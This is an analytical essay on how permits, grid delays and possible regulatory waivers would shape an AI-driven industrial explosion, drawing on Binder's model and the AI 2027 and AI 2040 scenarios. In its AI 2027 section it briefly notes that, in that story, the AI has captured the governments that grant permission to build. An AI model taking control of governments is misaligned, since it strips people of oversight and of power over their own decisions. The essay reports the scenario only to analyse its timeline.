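He thinks robot crews could finish a factory in three to six months, so his assumption leaves some room for error. One of his benchmarks is Tesla's figure of 168 days for its Shanghai factory. Tesla reported ten months to investors, but that would still give a lag of only about five months, so the main result doesn't depend on the shorter figure.

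The lags cover construction, transport, installation and commissioning, but not permitting. In a later version of the model, Binder explicitly removes regulatory time. He also leaves out order backlogs for machines such as transformers and counts only the time it takes to make them. That is reasonable for an economy that already has enough transformer factories, but it makes the model a poor guide to how long a developer ordering a transformer next year would wait.

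An economy would also need time to reach the fast-growing mix of industries. Binder models the quickest path from today's economy that keeps consumption at its present level. Machinery output can double within months because it starts from a small base. Electricity output takes about four years to double and about two more to double again, because the sector is already large and each new power plant needs a lot of capital.

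### Waiting before the money is spent

Binder doesn't calculate what institutional delay would do to these rates. The calculations that follow add it to his model and are not his.

Suppose every plant needs five years of permits and grid studies before construction, and developers commit almost no resources until they have approval. Once the first approvals arrive, the delay need not slow growth, because developers can apply for each plant five years before they want to build it and meanwhile build the approved ones on schedule.

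Developers have to apply for far more than they are building now. If construction grows at rate g and approval takes L years, applications must cover e^(gL) times today's building rate. With a five-year process, that is 2^5 = 32 times if output doubles every year, and 19 times at Binder's rate of 0.59. In an economy growing at 3 per cent a year, it is only 1.16 times, so developers today can mostly ignore the problem.

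If the economy doubled every year, pending applications would cover about 45 years of construction at today's rate, compared with five years if it weren't growing. Agencies would need about nine times the capacity to process them at the same pace, and would then have to double that capacity every year. AI could do much of this work, as long as officials could still sign the results.

The first plants still have to wait for approval, so if nobody applies before the technology arrives, the build-out could start five years late. If the economy doubles every year, a five-year delay leaves it at 1/32 of the size it would otherwise have been at any later date, even though it grows just as fast.

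Early spending also has to be very small. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, capital grows about 19-fold in five years. If surveys and detailed design take 2 per cent of a plant's cost and developers pay for them five years before construction starts, they reduce potential growth as much as spending 38 per cent of the plant's cost at the start of construction (2 × 19).

### Waiting after the plant is built

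The faster an economy grows, the larger the share of its plants that sit idle because of delays after construction. If the number of plants doubles every year and each one waits a year for a grid connection, half of all the plants ever built were finished in the past year and are still idle, so the economy has to build two plants for every one in use. In general, a delay after construction multiplies the capital needed by e^(g × delay), where g is the continuous growth rate.

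At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, Binder's six-month lag for structures gives a multiplier of e^(0.59 × 0.5) = 1.34. Waiting two more years for a grid connection raises it to e^(0.59 × 2.5), or about 4.4. At a 5 per cent interest rate, a two-year wait adds only about 10 per cent to the cost of capital, so an investor used to today's economy would badly underestimate the cost of leaving a plant idle.

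The economy couldn't keep growing at 0.59 while building 4.4 times as much as it used. Growth would slow, which would reduce the multiplier, until the two were consistent. The new growth rate would be roughly 0.70, the rate without lags, divided by the average multiplier for structures and equipment, which each make up about half of the capital. With Binder's lags the average is 1.20, which gives his 0.59. If everything took two years longer, growth would settle at about 0.33 and the multiplier for structures would fall to 2.3.

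The same approximation shows what a two-year wait would do at other points in a project.

| When the two-year wait falls | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone spends money, with applications filed early enough | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Halfway through construction, such as a court order halting work | 0.39 | 1.8 years |
| After the plant is finished | 0.33 | 2.1 years |

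When a delay occurs in a project matters as much as how long it lasts. A two-year wait for a grid connection slows steady growth more than a permit that takes five years to get but that developers can apply for in advance.

These figures are rough. For a two-year lag on structures alone, and without the higher cost of mining and energy, the approximation gives a growth rate of 0.45 and Binder's full model gives 0.49, so the approximation probably overstates the slowdown a little. It also assumes that every new building and machine has to wait. If only a quarter of new capital had to wait, growth would settle at about 0.45, with a doubling time of 1.5 years. Owners can also find other uses for idle equipment, as the operator of the Stade gas terminal did when it sent its ship to Jordan.

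The effect on the first few years could be larger. In Binder's transition model, electricity output takes 2.4 years to double with no lags, 4.1 years with an average lag of six months, and 5.6 years with an average lag of a year. Each extra six months of lag therefore adds roughly a year and a half. If that pattern held for longer lags, adding a two-year wait for connections to the six-month lag would lengthen the first doubling from about four years to about ten.

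According to the summary of Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, output could double roughly every year "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". These results qualify that claim. It could be true under rules that developers can satisfy in advance, but not under rules that leave finished plants idle for years. Binder's article makes a different, political argument, that some country would allow the build-out.

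### How far to trust the numbers

Developers are unlikely to apply for 32 times as many plants as they are building, because they would need sites for them and lenders who believed in customers who don't yet exist. If developers expected output to grow 40 per cent a year and it doubled each year instead, they would have applied for 5.4 times as many plants as they are building today, about a sixth of what was needed. Permits would then hold back growth even though the permitting process was no slower than before.

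Designs could also become outdated before they are approved. A developer with a five-year-old permit might want to build a newer design, and even swapping one model of inverter for another can require a new grid study. Governments could avoid some of this by approving standard designs or preparing whole zones before anyone knows exactly what will be built there. Shortening the process from five years to one would also help, by reducing the required applications from 32 times today's building rate to twice today's rate. A permit delay that has no effect in the steady-growth calculation could therefore still be a serious obstacle in practice.

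Another weakness is that a sector in the tables can hide a bottleneck. The economists Jones and Tonetti describe production as a chain in which the weakest links limit total output. For example, only a few forges can make rotors for gas turbines, and they are a tiny part of the metal industry. Binder's model assumes that such specialised suppliers grow in step with everything else.

Advanced computer chips may be a more serious bottleneck. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* suggests that chip production probably has the longest delays of the ways AI could speed up its own progress. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt expect a shortage of skilled workers to limit chip factories over the next decade, though they think a significant expansion is plausible. AI that could do this skilled work would ease the shortage.

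Binder doubts that chips would be the bottleneck, but he acknowledges that he hasn't studied the question in detail and that a broad sector could hide one. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, making robots and chips ten times as expensive cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from about eleven months to eighteen. Binder writes that such an increase would not significantly affect growth. Growth would still be very fast, but the slowdown is larger than the one from all the construction lags in his main estimate.

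The age of the tables could bias the result in either direction. The 2017 methods were designed around human workers, so an automated economy could drop offices and driver's cabs and choose cheaper, shorter-lived machines. Binder estimates that such changes, using only methods that already exist or once did, could shorten the doubling time to four to eight months. But he also finds that the maximum growth rate implied by American tables has more than halved since 1947, because manufacturers replaced workers with expensive machinery. If that trend has continued since 2017, a newer table would give a lower baseline growth rate.

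Faster methods would also make connection delays hold growth much further below its physical maximum than in Binder's main case. If output could double every six months, a finished plant that waited two years for its connection would miss four doublings. To keep up that pace, the economy would have to build 16 plants for each one in use, which it couldn't sustain.

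## Judging whether governments will waive the rules

A chance to double output every year or two would give governments a strong reason to waive rules that slow building. Some writers on AI think that reason would be enough, while others expect laws and institutions to hold AI back for decades. Few discuss building permits specifically, so a forecaster has to work out which parts of each argument apply to permits.

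### The case that resistance gives way

Binder accepts that regulation would slow an industrial build-out but thinks stopping one would be very hard. He argues that the profits from automated production would be enormous, so governments would always be tempted to allow it. States and countries also compete, so any that refused would see the factories built next door. And because companies could build an automated economy almost anywhere, he thinks one willing government would be enough.

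The gains may well be as large as he expects, but they often go to people whose consent the project doesn't need. By the industry estimate quoted earlier, a 100-megawatt AI data centre can bring in $1 billion a year. Its owner could pay 10,000 residents $10,000 each with a tenth of one year's revenue. Payments on that scale might change many votes. Without them, a town that expects noise and higher electricity bills has little reason to care how much the owner earns.

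Rivalry affects national governments more than town councils. In the Roll Call opinion article *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026), two former US senators urge Congress to avoid a "misguided panic" over data centres so that America can win the AI race. The pressure would grow once one country had visibly started, because in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. But a government can also slow a rival by refusing to sell it chips or machines, without changing any rules at home.

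Finding one willing government is the easiest condition to meet. Suppose 20 governments each have an independent 10 per cent chance of waiving their rules. The chance that at least one does is 88 per cent (1 − 0.9^20), but on average only two will. The argument that some government would agree therefore supports a scenario in which somebody builds very fast much more strongly than one in which the United States or most of the world does.

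A country willing to waive its rules also needs more than permission to build. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to host a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The country has money, gas and a government that can approve projects quickly, but the campus needs American chips, and the US government decides whether to license their export.

A data centre is an easy case because it can send its output abroad by cable. An industrial economy needs ports or railways that can handle transformers weighing hundreds of tonnes, water for cooling and chip-making, and a grid that can supply the first factories. It also needs suppliers, and a small country would at first have to import most of its machinery. If the countries that make turbines kept their rules on new factories, the resulting delays would also hold up the permissive country's turbine orders.

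### The case that resistance holds

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because companies have to turn new methods into products, organisations have to change how they work, and safety rules slow adoption where mistakes are costly. They give the example of electricity, whose benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines.

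The electricity example fits existing firms better than new sites. A company building on empty land has no old layout to replace, and AI could do much of the design work. But an empty site usually needs more permits than an existing factory, so the company would face permitting delays instead.

Binder replies that AI workers would join the economy more like skilled employees than like a new kind of machine, and that slow adoption would delay the build-out by a few years at most. A critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, agrees that adoption is slow where safety matters but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea of a sudden leap in AI's abilities, so their timetable doesn't directly address a scenario that assumes one.

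Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He lists human constraints among the limits on powerful AI and says regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts. He expects intelligence to find ways around such limits over time, for example by helping to create jurisdictions where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy. He also argues that an AI with good values would not want to break the law, which leaves people to change it.

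Governments can take a long time to lift a rule. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, and no president ordered the ban's repeal until 2025. The ban cost the country much less than a ban on automated factories would, so it is weak evidence about how long a very expensive rule could last.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, judge it "unlikely" (a probability of 10 to 33 per cent on their scale) that regulation will block explosive growth, which they define as world output growing by more than 30 per cent in a year. They expect controls on AI to be more like nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, than like the regulation of nuclear energy, because AI could bring enormous wealth and military advantage.

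That range concerns whether rules on training and using AI could hold growth down for decades, so a scenario writer can't use it as the chance that building permit requirements stay in force. A ten-year delay in building power plants would be compatible with the range.

Erdil and Besiroglu's main historical example can be read both ways. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and restricting exports of machinery. Smugglers defeated the bans, but smuggling can't get a power station built without planning permission. Parliament also kept the policy for about sixty years even though it was failing. Erdil and Besiroglu leave open whether regulatory delays get shorter as a technology becomes more valuable, and the forecast for waivers depends heavily on the answer.

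### Votes against data centres

Public opinion in the United States is moving away from waivers. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres and took the restrictive side in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Across all the measures, 77 per cent of voters opposed data-centre development (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

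These places don't represent the whole country. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, which people organise where they are already angry, and some of the votes were only advisory. But in an October poll, 71 per cent of people in Ohio favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Ohio and Illinois, which each have more than 200 data centres, held 28 of the 41 votes. Those communities evidently haven't come to support data centres through familiarity with them, although they may just have had more new projects to oppose.

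State governments have been more cautious than local governments about pausing construction. New York imposed a one-year moratorium, and Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, say the industry feared other Democrats would copy it. Governors and legislators elsewhere hesitated, but by August at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, according to Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*.

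A state that wants data centres could override its towns. When San Marcos became the first Texas city to ban them, a state senator promised a legal challenge (Hallas, 2026, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*). Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) notes that states have overridden local limits on housing, but doubts that they will do so for data centres, which are so unpopular. If that is right, developers will depend on finding places willing to accept them.

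The measure with broad support in Congress would add a rule instead of waiving one. The House overwhelmingly passed a bill that would require state regulators to consider charging data centres the full cost of their electricity, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). Such a rule might still help developers in the long run, since higher electricity bills are one of the main complaints about data centres.

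A government that favours fast construction can still stop particular projects. On December 22, 2025, while the administration was speeding up reviews for other energy projects, the Interior Department cited national security and suspended work on five offshore wind projects that already had federal approval. Judges let all five resume within about six weeks. When speed depends on an official's discretion, lenders have to consider who will hold the office next and which technologies that person will favour.

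### Special zones

South Korea comes close to meeting Binder's conditions. Its president wants AI projects to move "with the speed of lightning", and Samsung and SK hynix have pledged 800 trillion won ($565 billion) for a chip cluster in the southwest, according to The Korea Times' *Lee urges earliest possible implementation of AI-related investment projects*. As of August 2026, the government planned to pass a special zone law by the end of the year.

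*재계, 초광역특구 규제완화 환영…"신속한 입법 필요"* (권, 2026) reports that the proposed law contains about 320 exemptions that companies could choose from, including shorter environmental assessments. The government also wants to cut the time needed to prepare a chip industrial park from more than ten years to under five by running permits, land compensation and design in parallel. Much of that saving would come from overlapping the steps rather than abolishing any.

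The ruling party introduced the chip cluster bill in October in two versions, one with exemptions from working-time rules and one without. Unions opposed the exemptions, and the party's floor leader declined to set a deadline (Jung, 2026, *Ruling party introduces chip cluster bill as union opposes labor exemptions*). In late November, 150 days after the government announced the projects, parliament had not begun reviewing the bill (정, 2026, *1600조 투자 풀어줄 법, 150일째 심사 첫발도 못 뗐다*). The government still hopes to designate the first zones in the first half of 2027.

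Five months is not long for a law of this size, and this one may well pass. But the chip cluster's site is a military airport whose functions won't all have moved until 2028, so passing the law sooner might not let the main construction work start any earlier.

A narrower bill for the province of North Jeolla has got further, clearing its first parliamentary committee on December 2, about eight months after its introduction. It contains 31 exemptions and support measures, eight of them for AI and data centres. According to *전북특별법 개정안, 국회 행안위 통과…새만금 '날개'* (김, 2026), it would also require the national government to find a remedy for the region's saturated grid.

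American and European zones remain proposals. rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* calls for US zones that could each hold at least five gigawatts of AI computing. The government would offer federal land, emergency environmental reviews and priority orders for turbines and transformers. Companies would have to protect their AI systems against theft and sabotage. One legal tool in the plan, an emergency clause in the White House's environmental rules, no longer exists.

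The European plan, CFG's *Special Compute Zones*, proposes a single permitting office with a 180-day deadline. Projects that met set standards would go ahead by default, so the plan changes the procedure but keeps the standards. It favours old coal-plant sites because their strong grid connections help with power supply, the industry's biggest concern. CFG contrasts Europe's permitting delays of more than four years with an AI supercomputer built in four months. The supercomputer is presumably the one at xAI's first Memphis site, a converted factory with turbines that lacked permits.

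Special economic zones also have opponents. AI Now Institute's *Oppose State “Special Economic Zones”* argues that they give companies tax breaks but rarely benefit local residents. Sharing a zone's revenue with residents would answer part of that objection and might make the legislation easier to pass.

### Faster paperwork without a waiver

AI could also shorten institutional delays even if every rule stays in force. Agencies would need to buy the software and trust it, but in many cases legislatures would not have to vote.

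Early trials show large time savings on single tasks. In 2025 the British government tested Extract, a tool built on Google's Gemini model, at three local councils. It converted old planning records and maps into usable data in about three minutes each, compared with one to two hours by hand. That September, FERC's chairman, David Rosner, told grid operators that software had reproduced a grid study in ten days, with largely similar results, when the original took nearly two years. Reproducing a finished study is easier than running a new one, because engineers have already collected the data and developers have decided whether to stay in the queue. Neither trial measured how much sooner a project opened.

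The Cumberland gas plant's environmental review gives a rough idea of how much time software could save. If software had cut the time for everything except the public comment periods by four-fifths, the review would have taken about six months instead of 20. That estimate is probably optimistic, since some of the time was spent on fieldwork and waiting for other agencies.

Fixed comment periods would remain. Surveys of nesting birds would still have to wait for the nesting season, and landowners and tribes could still take their time deciding whether to agree to a project. Judges may use AI to read the files, but the parties still need time to respond to each other. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* makes a similar point about housing in London, where builders have long known how to design and build homes but planning rules and local opposition obstruct construction.

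Opponents can use AI as well. A British service called Objector already helps residents write objections to planning applications. Agencies might also use the time they save to write longer studies, because adding a chapter in case a judge asks for it would take almost no effort. Faster drafting would therefore save more time if courts or legislators also limited how much a study has to cover.

### Estimating the chance and date of a waiver

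A forecast that the government will cut red tape is too vague to use unless it specifies the rule, the place, the legal instrument and a date. The instrument matters because the quickest ones tend to cover the least or be the easiest to reverse.

| Instrument | Who decides | Evidence on speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency procedure | President or agency | US fast reviews began three months after the 2025 energy emergency | Courts or a successor can undo it, and state and local rules remain |
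| Emergency law | National legislature | Germany's gas terminal law took effect about three months after Russia's invasion | Covers a short list of projects |
| Zone law in normal times | National legislature | South Korea's had no parliamentary review after five months | Opponents can remove or delay the contested parts |
| Override of local rules | State legislature | Has worked for housing | Legislators answer to many of the same voters |
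| Local approval | Council or voters | One of 41 measures in November 2026 favoured developers | Covers one community |

For a law, the forecaster can estimate the chance of passage in an ordinary year and in a crisis year, then weight the two by how likely a crisis is. Suppose Congress has a 5 per cent chance of creating fast-build zones in an ordinary year and a 50 per cent chance in a crisis year, and one year in ten brings a crisis. These are invented figures. The annual chance is

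0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%

The chance of a waiver within four years is 1 − 0.905^4, or about 33 per cent, and it passes 50 per cent in the seventh year. More than half of the annual chance comes from the possibility of a crisis, so the forecaster should spend most effort on deciding what would count as one. If the arrival of powerful AI, or a rival's visible lead, counts as a crisis, the chance of a waiver within the first year is 50 per cent.

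If a law that passes has a 50 per cent chance of overriding state and local rules, and courts then have an 80 per cent chance of leaving it in force, the 33 per cent falls to 13 per cent. Each figure should assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. For example, a Congress frightened enough to create the zones would probably also be willing to override the states, so the chance of that step may be higher than 50 per cent.

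An estimate of when a waiver will add working plants should allow for construction time. German wind farms typically opened about two years after approval, so a waiver passed in 2029 might add few working plants before 2031. A scenario that shows them running in 2030 needs an earlier waiver or a reason to expect faster construction.

A forecaster should then change the estimate as evidence arrives. If South Korea passed a zone law with its main exemptions intact, similar laws elsewhere would look more likely. They would also look more likely if American towns reversed their bans after developers offered to pay residents or cover the cost of grid upgrades. More local bans, or a court ruling against the fast federal reviews, would make them look less likely. Progress in AI-assisted permitting could also lower the chance of a waiver, because a government that can finish a full review in six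 months gains less by waiving it.

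## Which scenario accelerations depend on waived rules

A scenario may mention a waiver briefly and then describe years of construction that may or may not depend on it. An analyst can check whether the construction depends on the waiver by rebuilding the schedule with and without it, much like the but-for method for finished projects. The main difference is that a scenario gives few dates, so the analyst has to estimate the rest.

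### The audit procedure

1. Copy out every claim that has a date and a physical quantity, such as a number of robots or gigawatts. Check exactly what the quantity counts.
2. Work backwards from each claim to what somebody must build first, including parts factories, power plants and mines.
3. Mark each step as engineering, capacity or waiver. Engineering covers process time and anything that better designs or management could shorten. Capacity covers backlogs, and waiver covers institutional delay that only a government can remove. Some steps need two marks.
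4. Rerun the timeline with no waiver, a partial waiver and a full one, keeping everything else the same. The partial waiver should cover only what one named authority can suspend, such as federal reviews but not state permits.
5. Repeat the three runs with faster and slower physical work, which can change how much a waiver saves.

If the date is the same in all three runs, the acceleration doesn't depend on the waiver, even if the text mentions it. If the date changes, the scenario also needs a reason to expect the government to grant the waiver in time.

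### A million robots a month

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025) is a year-by-year story about the arrival of superintelligence, with two endings. In the race ending, the United States and China are both using superintelligent AI to arm themselves by 2028. To build faster, they create special economic zones in which "AI acts as central planner and red tape is waived". The AI instructs human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the two countries are making a million robots a month.

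The story places the zones around the middle of 2028, which leaves about six months. That interval matters more than the calendar year. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) explains that the same team's next scenario moves full automation of AI research from 2027 to 2030.

A million robots a month is 12 million a year. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes to *AI 2027*, the figure covers every new kind of robot, including machines fixed to a factory floor. That makes the claim hard to test, since factories already make about 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners. The most demanding version is 12 million humanoid robots a year, about 750 times the 16,000 that Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate were made in 2025. Their study, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, assumes that people manage the factories, so it provides a baseline without superintelligence.

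At the factory density Denain and Rivière use, building 12 million humanoid robots a year would require about 130 million square feet of floor space, or roughly 44 plants the size of Ford's in Louisville. The world has enough car plants for this, and converting the Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles took eight to ten months.

Parts are a bigger problem. Each major joint of a humanoid needs a *reducer*, a precise gearbox that turns a motor's speed into enough force to move a limb. Current output of two types of reducer is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if robot makers bought all of it. The scenario would need 24 times as many. Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027, but the scenario needs it two years earlier. Robots with very dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers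 needed.

| Step | Mark | What still takes time under a full waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the robots | Engineering | Trials on real machines |
| Converting car plants | Engineering and capacity | Removing old production lines, then installing and adjusting new ones |
| Expanding reducer production | Capacity, and waiver if it needs new buildings | Getting machine tools and learning to cut gears accurately |
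| Staffing the plants | Capacity | Training roughly 50,000 to 140,000 operators, which can overlap with construction |
| Powering new sites | Capacity and waiver | Waiting for generators and transformers, and testing the connection |

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that superintelligent managers could convert factories about five times as fast as the United States did in the Second World War. It is unclear how much of this speed-up comes from waived rules. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Kokotajlo had guessed that people could reach a billion robots a year in five years with a wartime effort. He cut this to about one year if superintelligent AI directed the work and "government is waiving red tape". This speed-up is also about fivefold, but it combines the effects of the AI and the waived rules.

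One of the examples behind the assumption has the same problem. The notes cite, with caution, a claim that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. This is presumably xAI's first Memphis site, where running turbines without air permits also saved time.

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, discusses money, government support and factories separately. His wartime example is Willow Run, a Ford plant that was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government asked for it. A fivefold speed-up would cut those three years to about seven months, close to the scenario's pace. Alexander is sceptical that superintelligence could do it even in a year. He also expects the first robots to come from existing car factories in ordinary cities, and zones on empty land to follow later.

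This order matters for the audit because a working car plant already has buildings, a grid connection and most of its permits. A waiver would therefore save little time there, but it would help more with new parts factories.

### Three runs of the robot timeline

The following schedule is a rough reconstruction, not a forecast by any of these writers. In it, work starts on July 1, 2028, and the reducers need new factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a factory takes six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. If the physical work takes nine months, rules could account for up to 15 months of a two-year Western build. This probably overstates the effect of rules, because Tesla's factories suggest that ready land and available builders also matter.

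The schedule adds an assumed six months to bring the new production lines up to full output. The partial waiver removes federal rules but leaves state and local approvals, which are also assumed to take six months. Converting the car plants takes about eight months, so they are ready before the reducer factories and don't delay the schedule.

The columns show when production reaches a million robots a month if physical work goes at the best recent pace, or at 2.5 or five times that pace.

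| Run | Approval time | Best recent pace | 2.5 times as fast | Five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full waiver | None | End of September 2029 | End of December 2028 | End of September 2028 |
| Partial waiver | 6 months | End of March 2030 | End of June 2029 | End of March 2029 |
| No waiver | 15 months | End of December 2030 | End of March 2030 | End of December 2029 |

Reaching a million a month by the scenario's date requires both a full waiver and physical work at least 2.5 times as fast as the best recent projects. Production would reach that rate 15 months late with the faster work alone and nine months late with the waiver alone. The schedule also allows no time for Congress to pass the law that a full American waiver would need.

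All these dates are optimistic because they depend on every factory starting at once and on machine tools being available. Denain and Rivière think that, with human managers, making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year is plausible three years after a surge in demand, and that making more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

The result depends heavily on whether reducers need new buildings. If companies could make reducers in converted plants as quickly as they could assemble the robots, the approval time would mostly disappear and the waiver would save almost nothing. China can already build factories in under a year and has many reducer makers, so its share of the robots depends less on a waiver. But American companies might not be able to buy Chinese reducers during an arms race. A writer who wants to keep the 2028 date could make the scenario more convincing by explaining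 where the reducers come from.

### What happens after the first million

The waiver matters more once the robots start building on new land. In *AI 2027*, a fully independent zone economy would double in about a year, but trade with the rest of the economy shortens the actual doubling time at first. *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics* shows that such outside investment gives an automated sector a head start but does not change its long-run growth rate.

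Kokotajlo and Lifland support the one-year figure by comparing a car factory's weight with that of the cars it makes in a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tons. The comparison is weak evidence because it leaves out the steelworks, battery factories and mines that supply the plant. Binder's estimate of 1.2 years, which includes suppliers, is better evidence for the figure.

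If each finished plant waited two years for a grid connection, the doubling time would rise from one year to about 1.9 years, by the approximation used earlier for Binder's model. Zones in remote deserts would be especially exposed to this delay unless they generated their own power.

A waiver can't account for all of the later growth. Robot production that starts at 12 million a year and doubles annually would add only about 17 million robots in 2029, roughly a fifth of the world's annual motor vehicle production. Yet in the scenario, the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030. That requires much better technology, and the notes suggest that doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or less.

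In 2030 the AI also gets permission to build in areas where people live. This depends directly on a political decision, and in the story the AI has already captured the governments that make it. The story doesn't assume that governments have abandoned all regulation, though. In 2028 new medicines still go through the US drug regulator, faster than before but "excruciatingly" slowly.

### When the rules set the speed on purpose

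The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Participating countries confine AI-run industry to monitored zones and limit growth in the production of robots and computing power to fourfold a year.

Companies need a permit for each robot and can trade these permits. Each permit is a share of a national limit, unlike permission to build a factory. In 2032 the American limit is 80 million robots, and a permit costs about $200,000.

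The permit price shows whether the limit is holding production back. If factories could supply 100 million robots that customers wanted but the limit were 80 million, buyers would compete for permits and push up their price. If factories could make only 40 million, there would be spare permits, and they would cost almost nothing. The robots might still be expensive, but that would reflect a shortage of factory capacity.

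A price of $200,000 therefore means that, in the story, companies could make and sell more robots than the law allows. The permit could also cost far more than the machine. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd estimates that a humanoid costs about $100,000 today and expects the cost to fall by about 20 per cent each time production doubles, which would bring it to about $11,000 after ten doublings (100,000 × 0.8^10). Buyers might still find the permit worthwhile, because Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) values the work of a robot running day and night at about $240,000 a year, enough to pay for the permit in ten months. Later buyers could earn less if wages fell as robots multiplied.

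In *AI 2027*, the factories can appear on time only if the waiver removes delays, so restoring the rules could make the timeline unworkable. In Plan A, the permit limit holds production below what the factories could achieve, so removing it would speed up growth. The scenario recommends this limit as a policy, rather than using it to stand in for missing machines or an omitted construction step.

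The robot limit can determine how fast production grows only if everything else production depends on can grow quickly enough. Hamamoto reports economic growth in the scenario of about 50 per cent in 2032, while Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, give about 85 per cent by 2032–33. At 85 per cent a year, output doubles in about 1.1 years, slightly faster than Binder's maximum for existing production methods. This rate isn't fully comparable with Binder's, because economic output includes AI services as well as physical goods. Even so, the robot limit is likely to hold back production only if factories have become much better than today's.

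Electricity is another physical constraint. In the scenario, world computing power reaches the equivalent of 60 billion H100s, a widely used AI chip, in 2034. *AI 2027* assumes in its notes that 2.5 million of these draw 2 gigawatts, or 800 watts each. At that rate, 60 billion would need 48 terawatts, while the world's power plants now produce about 3.5 terawatts on average. Even chips ten times as efficient would need more electricity than the world now generates. The zones would therefore need huge numbers of new power plants, all of which would have to be equipped and commissioned.

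Those plants also need approval. If every factory and power station in a zone went through today's procedures, production might never reach the limit, and the permit price would fall. Plan A therefore probably needs fast construction approvals inside the zones as well as a strict limit on robots. Three runs of its timeline would look like this:

- With ordinary construction permits, factories grow slowly and robot permits may be nearly worthless.
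- With fast approvals and the robot limit, production follows the path in the scenario.
- With fast approvals and no limit, production grows faster until equipment, materials or power runs short.

The scenario changes the rules for only a small part of the world. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* quotes the scenario's description of 2036, in which strip mines and city-sized robot factories fill the industrial zones. New residential towers stand where zoning rules won't block them, and the other 99 per cent of the world looks much as it did before. The essay raises the questions of who would decide which neighbourhoods become industrial and what would happen to people who refuse to sell. A zone's schedule should include time to settle those disputes.

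Plan A's main political assumption is that rival governments keep a costly limit in place. They would have some financial reason to do so. If buyers paid $200,000 for each of the 80 million American permits, the US government would collect $16 trillion, more than the roughly $12 trillion needed for the scenario's first payment of $45,000 to every American adult. But each country could also gain by secretly exceeding the limit.

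Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the United States makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries behave as they normally would. According to Hamamoto, five of the scenario's authors put the chance of Plan A happening at 3 to 15 per cent. The plan may still be worth recommending, but its growth rates shouldn't be used as a forecast.

### Tenfold output from human workers

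Forethought divides an industrial explosion into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace them, and finally machines built at a very small scale make copies of themselves in days or weeks. The first stage resembles the workers with smartphones in *AI 2027*. It could raise physical output about tenfold:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run organisations) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or roughly 10

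The gains may overlap, since well-run companies are productive partly because they employ good workers. Even a worker who follows perfect instructions can't make a turbine blade's crystal grow faster, and ten times the output would need far more materials and power. Some of the tenfold gain would therefore have to wait for new factories and mines.

Forethought says the first stage could happen quite quickly in principle, but its speed will depend on "human adaptability, regulation and other human factors". Much of this stage needs no waiver, since a company can reorganise production or advise staff under existing law. But rules on monitoring workers could limit the use of cameras and microphones, and licensing could keep former office workers out of trades such as electrical work. If such rules prevented the increase in manual workers altogether, the gain would be about sixfold (2 × 3).

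For the second stage, Forethought estimates that the number of robots could initially double in about a year. One of its calculations starts with a robot that earns back its cost in five months, then lengthens the doubling time because factories would otherwise have to be built in weeks. This adjustment accounts for construction time but not permits, so an auditor would have to add any approval time separately.

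### Accelerations and what they depend on

| Acceleration | Engineering and capacity it needs | Political decision it needs | Effect of removing that decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: a million robots a month by the end of 2028 | Converted car plants, 24 times as many reducers if all are humanoids, very fast AI-managed work | Waived rules for new parts factories | About 15 months later, or almost no change if existing plants can make the parts |
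| *AI 2027*: zone economy doubling in about a year | New factories, mines and power plants | Fast approvals and grid connections | Doubling takes about 1.9 years if finished plants wait two years to connect |
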